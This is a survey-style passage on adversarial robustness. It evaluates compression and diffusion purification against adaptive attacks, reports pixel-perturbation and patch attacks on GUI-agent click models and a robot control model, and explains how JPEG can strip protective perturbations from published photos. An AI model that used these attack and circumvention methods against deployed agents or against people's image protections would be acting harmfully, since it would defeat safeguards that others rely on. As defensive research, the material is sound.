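Räber and colleagues argue that obfuscated gradients do not explain the advantage of realism. Hyperprior did have obfuscated gradients. It kept 78.72% accuracy at ε = 8 against PGD with its own gradient, but only 0.02% against BPDA with the U-Net. Replacing its gradient with random numbers made almost no difference to the attack, so the gradient contained no useful information. Against high-realism CRDR, however, PGD with the true gradient was more effective than BPDA. It lowered accuracy to 23.92%, compared with 26.64% for BPDA with the U-Net and 50.77% for BPDA with the identity function.

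They also measured how irregularly the loss varies around attacked images. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with low-realism CRDR and 0.32 with high-realism CRDR. By this measure, CRDR makes the attacker's search harder, but raising its realism does not increase the difficulty.

However, at ε = 16, BPDA with the U-Net did more damage to high-realism CRDR than the true gradient did. At ε = 8, a gradient computed at a lower realism setting also beat the system's own gradient. Athalye and colleagues list both as warning signs. The comparison was also uneven, since the U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the other for 10.

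Running PGD for longer shows how much the small number of steps mattered. Räber and colleagues did this on 5,000 images.

| PGD steps | Low realism, ε = 4 | High realism, ε = 4 | Low realism, ε = 8 | High realism, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

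At ε = 8, the high-realism version lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy, which was falling slowly even between 200 and 400 steps. High-realism CRDR remained about four times as accurate as the low-realism version, and JPEG was still last, at 0.02%. Realism therefore seems to make an attack harder, but 6% accuracy on attacked images is too low for a usable defence.

The successful perturbations followed the structure of the picture, mainly along the edges of objects. With high realism, they also changed the texture that the decoder generated. The attacker had put the perturbation in parts of the image that the compressor preserves, much as low-frequency attacks do with JPEG.

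The same paper corrects an earlier claim by Räber and others that repeated compression strengthens the defence. When each image was compressed 50 times, accuracy at ε = 8 was 67.92% if the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% if the attacker used the gradient of a single round.

### Purification with diffusion models

Guo and colleagues had dropped pixels at random and rebuilt the image on the assumption that its total variation is low. Diffusion purification follows the same plan with a better model of what images look like. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a defence called DiffPure, which first turns the attacked image x′ into

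√α · x′ + √(1 − α) · noise

and then lets the diffusion model remove the noise. At their CIFAR-10 setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 grey levels, five times the usual budget of 8. The model fills in whatever the noise has hidden with plausible detail.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike, but too much noise also hides the object, so the amount is a compromise. Their bound on the distance between the purified and the clean image is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. Like the bounds from compressed sensing, it does not guarantee that the purified image is closer to the clean image than the attacked image was.

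In its first evaluation, DiffPure reached 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same type without extra training data. On ImageNet at ε = 4, it reached 40.93% with a ResNet-50, compared with 37.89%. The evaluation used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and computed the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising, which saves memory.

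Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that this gradient was too inaccurate. They used fewer denoising steps so that they could differentiate the process directly, and attacked it using PGD averaged over the defence's random choices. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 46.84%, while a comparable adversarially trained network kept 66.01% under PGD. On ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy fell only slightly, to 38.71%, but the attack ran for 20 steps instead of 200.

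Testing DiffPure with BPDA would not have revealed the problem, since DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably, so the identity function approximates them poorly, though it approximates JPEG and simple filters well.

Keeping the purified image close to the input can itself weaken the defence. Lee and Kim tested GDMP, a purifier that can steer its denoising so that the output resembles the received image. Without steering, its accuracy under PGD was 38.44%. Steering by squared error lowered this to 24.06%, and by structural similarity to 6.88%, although clean accuracy rose from 87.70% to 93.75%. The received image contains the perturbation, so an output that closely matches it is likely to contain the perturbation too.

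Later work has lowered the estimates further. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging gradients over all random purifications can misdirect the attack, and that judging each image by one purification understates the risk. If a purified image gets the wrong label 20% of the time, an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, dispute the central idea that diffusion returns an attacked image to the set of natural ones. They prove that a gradient attack steers the diffusion model itself to produce adversarial outputs. They report that the defence "collapses" once a test allows for randomness and repeated submission.

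Some newer purifiers resist attacks better. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two standard diffusion purifiers under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, and substantially higher accuracy for its own method. The attack is guided by perceptual similarity instead of the usual per-pixel limit, so the 0.0% result is not comparable with the figures for ε = 8.

Purifiers are still tested only lightly because testing them takes so much computation. Räber and colleagues attacked a simplified version of Lee and Kim's improved purifier for 100 steps at ε = 8. Each processor could handle 16 images a day, and they estimated an accuracy of about 20% from 64 images. *NADD* (2026), another new purifier, was still tested with only 20 attack steps on ImageNet. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, but uses a version of it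 with full gradients to keep its results comparable with adversarial training.

Transformations that need little computation are still vulnerable to adaptive attacks in newer settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web pages. On 60 pages from online shops, accuracy with JPEG at quality 60 was 40.0% against an attacker unaware of the defence and 8.3% against one who adapted to it.

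### Compared with adversarial training

Realistic compressors and diffusion models withstand stronger attacks than JPEG and total variation minimisation do, so the earlier failures were partly due to those two methods. Whether cleaning images is worthwhile depends on how it compares with adversarial training. The table compares ImageNet results at ε = 4.

| Defence | Classifier | PGD steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
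|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | ResNet-50 | 400 | 71.02% | 0.26% |
| CRDR, high realism | ResNet-50 | 400 | 62.02% | 19.22% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | ResNet-50 | 20 | 70.74% | 42.15% |
| Adversarial training | ResNet-50 | 20 | 63.86% | 39.11% |
| Adversarial training, 11 leading models | larger networks | 10 | 75.94–81.48% | 58.00–70.66% |

The last row comes from Räber and colleagues, who took the best models with public weights from RobustBench, a ranking of robust classifiers. At ε = 8 the same models kept between 38.84% and 51.10%. They lead the other rows partly because their networks are larger and newer. An attack of 10 steps is also a mild test.

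Among the ResNet-50 rows, Lee and Kim's purifier is slightly ahead of adversarial training, with better clean accuracy. However, a short attack gives a fairly accurate figure for adversarial training but can give a badly inflated one for a purifier. In the paper by Nie and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 39.11% under 20 steps of PGD and 37.89% under AutoAttack, a difference of about one point. High-realism CRDR lost 17 points between 10 and 400 steps. Lee and Kim's purifier also needs more than an hour for 100 images on a processor where CRDR takes 1.5 seconds.

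Combining these defences with adversarial training has not helped. CRDR lowered the robust accuracy of all 11 leading models, in the best case from 70.66% to 66.76% at ε = 4. Lee and Kim found the same with diffusion on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network fell from 69.03% to 58.24%, and to 52.97% with more noise. Nie and colleagues had reported a gain from this combination, but they measured it using the gradient that later proved inaccurate. Räber and colleagues suggest that compression may remove features that the robust networks have learned to rely on, or that these networks may have become too specialised in ImageNet images with exactly the kind of noise that PGD produces.

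## Whether the perturbation or the compression comes first

JPEG compression can remove a perturbation only if the attacker adds it before the image is compressed. At quality 75, for example, compression removes a faint checkerboard from a plain grey block, but if the attacker adds the checkerboard afterwards, the classifier receives it in full.

An attacker needs to anticipate the compression only if it comes after the perturbation. Some people perturb their own photographs to make it harder for AI systems to learn from them or edit them. These people have to act first, and anyone who wants to use the photographs can try to counter the protection years later.

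### Compression after an attack that ignored it

Several papers from 2026 that introduce new attacks still include JPEG as a simple baseline defence. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) tested it on two models that AI agents use to operate software. Each model receives a screenshot and an instruction and returns the position to click. The attacker did not know about the JPEG compression and could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click misses the right element, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the click lands on an element the attacker chose.

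| Model | Cleaning | Correct clicks, no attack | Untargeted attack success | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | None | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas | JPEG, quality 75 | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas | Slight blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround | None | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround | JPEG, quality 75 | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround | Slight blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

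A slight blur worked about as well as JPEG, so the result does not depend on how JPEG rounds. Some of the remaining "successes" may not be due to the attack. The attack test used only tasks that the model solved on the original screenshot, and every miss counted as a success for the attacker. JPEG alone caused OS-Atlas to fail on at least 63 tasks it had solved before, about 6% of the 1,071 tasks in the untargeted test. Compression may therefore explain up to 6 of the 19.6 percentage points.

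*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) tested JPEG against an attacker unaware of the compression and one who adapts to it. The attack places a small, visible patch in the view of the camera on a robot's wrist. The robot's control model, π₀, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Tae and Lee compressed the images at five quality settings from 95 to 10 and ran 100 simulated trials for each of four task suites. They measured attack success relative to the robot's performance at the same quality without the patch, so failures caused by compression alone do not count.

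At quality 75 and above, the patch still caused 75–100% of otherwise successful trials to fail on two suites, and 38–94% on another. At qualities of about 50 or lower, this share fell to 0–12% on all three. On the fourth suite, which has longer tasks, it stayed at 16–21% even at quality 10. Without the patch, the robot completed 71–100% of its tasks across the five settings, compared with 87–98% without compression.

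The patch remains in the image after compression, so its effect must have depended on details within it that the rounding altered. An adaptive attacker can choose details that survive. When Tae and Lee included JPEG in the computation of the patch, attack success at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%. This is still far below the nearly 100% achieved without compression, and they consider JPEG a useful mitigation that needs no training. However, they tested only one adaptive attack, and a better one might succeed more often. Compression always comes after a physical patch is made, so the patch's designer also has good reason to plan for it.

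A defence is harder to judge by single images when it protects a robot or other agent that acts over time. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with a world model, a learned internal model of how the surroundings change. Such an agent carries a memory from frame to frame, so an error in one frame can affect later decisions. The paper measures the share of lost performance that each cleaning method restored, where 0 means no improvement, 1 means full recovery and a negative value means that cleaning made performance worse.

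Against attackers unaware of the defence, JPEG compression and a median filter restored more performance than random noise did. They also lost more of their benefit when the attacker adapted, partly because noise had provided little benefit to begin with. No method restored performance completely, even against unaware attackers.

The results varied greatly between tasks. Cleaning helped most when a simulated robot had to slide a plate, perhaps because the plate, table and goal remain recognisable in a coarse picture. It helped least when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. The researchers suggest that cleaning blurs the thin pole, whose exact angle the agent needs to know. A small error in that angle can quickly end the task. One of the four agents, Dreamer-Pro, performed worse on average under attack with cleaning than with no defence.

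### Small networks and the cost on ordinary images

Cleaning may also help less on small networks designed for cameras and other devices with little computing power. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) compares the larger ResNet50 with two such networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. Both save computation by processing each channel of the image separately before combining the channels. The test used 500 small photographs that all three networks classified correctly, and FGSM attacks designed without accounting for the cleaning.

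At the smallest perturbation budget, JPEG at quality 50 restored the correct label for 22.1% of the successfully attacked images on ResNet50, 18.3% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. Reducing the number of grey levels to 16 restored 52.2% on ResNet50 and 16.3% on MobileNetV2. With larger perturbations, no method restored more than 9% on MobileNetV2.

Mukta and colleagues attribute these differences to the networks' architecture. The evidence for JPEG is thin because the margins of error for ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 overlap, which leaves only EfficientNetB0, whose measurements look faulty. The reported difference between its original and attacked images corresponds to about 150 grey levels per pixel value at every budget, although the smallest budget should change each value by less than one level. The researchers attribute this to the network's internal scaling and exclude the network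 from their comparison of image quality. If the network did receive images so different from the originals, JPEG's failure to restore them has little to do with adversarial perturbations.

Compression lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on unattacked images from 100% to 91.0% at quality 90, 84.2% at quality 75 and 80.4% at quality 50. In the *Shield* experiments, compression at quality 50 lowered a 50-layer network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by only about 3 points. The drop was smaller partly because the 500 photographs in the EfficientNetB0 test were all correctly classified beforehand, so compression could only introduce errors, whereas in an ordinary test it also corrects a few.

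Mukta and colleagues propose using the cleaning to detect attacks instead. The system would classify each image with and without cleaning, and flag it as adversarial if the two outputs differ greatly. Their data do not support this rule, because cleaning changed the answer for many ordinary images but rarely returned an attacked image to its correct label. If the outputs for attacked images stay the same, as they argue, the rule would mostly flag ordinary images. But cleaning can also change an attacked image from one wrong label to another, which their recovery figures do not record.

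### Compression before the attack

Images are often compressed long before they reach a classifier. Social media platforms compress uploads, and devices with slow connections compress pictures before sending them. An attacker who gains access to the compressed picture can perturb it. One group of researchers tested attacks on already compressed images in 2026 and concluded that compression can make attacks more effective.

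In the researchers' most striking comparison, a ResNet-18 had 79.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images. After an FGSM attack, accuracy was 23.4% on ordinary images and 8.5% on images compressed before the attack. Compressing the ordinary images after the attack raised accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%.

Compressing an image before it is attacked can make the attack more likely to succeed. One proposed explanation is that compression reduces the margin by which the correct label's score leads the others. Suppose an image has a margin of 4 points, compression lowers it to 3, and an attack removes one point for each grey level of its budget. With a budget of 3.5 grey levels, the attack fails on the original image but succeeds on the compressed one.

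To test this account, the researchers took 100 correctly classified images and examined a grid of similar images around each. One axis followed the gradient of the loss, and the other was a random direction at right angles to it. As the JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the average margin shrank and the network mislabelled more of the grid. They also report a rise in the share of points with a negative margin, but this is not additional evidence, because a negative margin means a wrong label.

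In the grid experiment, the researchers moved each image to its place on the grid and then compressed it, whereas in the attack they compressed the image and then perturbed it. Only the centre of the grid, the compressed clean image, is the same in both. The margin could plausibly be smaller there because compression lowers the accuracy of networks that have not been trained on compressed images. If this is the cause, retraining on such images should remove much of the effect.

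The comparison between 23.4% and 8.5% does not seem to use equal budgets. The researchers also varied the budget for the same network and dataset, with these results for accuracy under attack:

| Budget, in grey levels | FGSM, ordinary images | FGSM, compressed first | PGD, ordinary images | PGD, compressed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 38.2% | 28.5% | 22.1% |
| 10 | 22.8% | 19.5% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
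| 15 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figure of 23.4% is close to the result for ordinary images at 10 grey levels, while 8.5% is the result for compressed images at 15. When the budgets are equal, compressing first lowers accuracy under FGSM by 0.7 to 3.9 points instead of 15. The gap narrows as the budget grows, although the researchers write that it widens. Elsewhere, they list the same 10.0% and 8.5% under a budget of about 8 grey levels, so the budgets in this table are uncertain.

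Their other results are mixed. In the main CIFAR-100 comparison, PGD was less effective on compressed images. It left 4.7% accuracy on ResNet-18 and 8.9% on ResNet-50, compared with almost zero on ordinary images. On ImageNet, FGSM left a ResNet-50 with 52.5% accuracy on ordinary images and 32.6% on compressed ones. But the reported distortion corresponds to about 49 grey levels for the ordinary images and 7 for the compressed ones. FGSM uses its full budget, so the two budgets cannot have been equal.

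The best evidence comes from six adversarially trained networks, which the researchers attacked on CIFAR-100 with a stated budget of 8 grey levels. Accuracy under PGD was 4.5 to 8.2 points lower when they compressed the images before the attack. Some of this loss may come from compression itself, which lowers accuracy even without an attack. Räber and colleagues cleaned images after the attack and also found that compression lowered the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

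Compressing an image before an attack offers no protection by itself and may make the attack slightly easier. It can help if the defender compresses the image again after the attack, as in the two-pass version of feature distillation. However, the good results for that method came from tests against attackers who did not expect the second compression.

### Perturbations that nobody can change after publication

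When people use perturbations to protect their photographs, compression becomes a way to get round the protection. One kind of protection produces "unlearnable examples", images altered so that a model trained on them performs badly on ordinary pictures. Another kind disrupts the image generators used to edit photographs or imitate an artist's style. Fawkes and LowKey alter portraits so that a face recognition system trained on them fails to recognise the person in other pictures.

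Perturbations meant to protect published photographs have a weakness that ordinary attacks do not. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that users perturb a picture once, before publishing it, and that the perturbation must then fool every future model. An attacker can compute a new perturbation when a new defence defeats the old one, but a person cannot change a photograph that someone else has already collected. The collector does not need to study the protection, because later progress in computer vision may defeat it.

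Compression is one of the simplest ways for a published perturbation to fail, and it often happens by accident. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reports that several perturbations meant to prevent editing stopped working after JPEG compression. In its experiments, Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, could again edit the protected images realistically once they were compressed. The paper also notes that taking a screenshot may compress a picture.

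Unlearnable examples have shown the same weakness. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on protected CIFAR-10 images reached only about 10% accuracy, no better than chance. After JPEG compression of the training images, accuracy rose to 85–88%. Unprotected images compressed in the same way gave 85–91%, so compression removed nearly all the protection. Compression also lowered the accuracy attainable from unprotected images, which gave 94.6% when uncompressed. One version of the paper's own method also lost its effect after compression.

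Designers of protective perturbations have responded much as adaptive attackers do, by accounting for compression when they compute the perturbation. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that compression raised the accuracy of models trained on protected images by 38% on average across four methods. Optimising the perturbation through a differentiable version of JPEG restored much of the protection, which held at several quality settings. Shin and Song had used the same technique to defeat JPEG as a defence.

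Other designs use frequencies that JPEG preserves. *MetaCloak-JPEG* concentrates its perturbation in low and middle frequencies, and the pattern's structure was still recognisable after compression at qualities 75 and 50. The typical change was about 6 grey levels per value. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) spreads the perturbation over all frequencies, so that no filter aimed at one band can remove it. Models trained on these images did little better than random guessing across a wide range of JPEG qualities, even when the researchers added a low-pass filter.

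Frequency content also helps explain why some protections are easier to remove than others. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) compares several protections against image generators. A filter designed to remove fine noise largely undid one of them, AdvDM. The researchers attribute this to the larger share of high frequencies in AdvDM's perturbations.

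More recent evidence suggests that JPEG can no longer be relied on to defeat these protections in general. *PREEMPT* (2026), which tests methods that protect images against editing, found that JPEG, blur and brightness changes had comparatively minor effects, while cropping and resizing weakened protection most. This does not directly contradict the 2023 results, because *PREEMPT* scored protection by semantic similarity, whereas the earlier experiments looked at whether edits succeeded. *PREEMPT* also tested AdvDM, so newer protection designs cannot fully explain the difference.

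A perturbation that survives JPEG may still fail against another transformation. Its designer must anticipate every transformation that someone might apply later, while a person who wants to use the photograph can keep trying transformations on a saved copy until one works.
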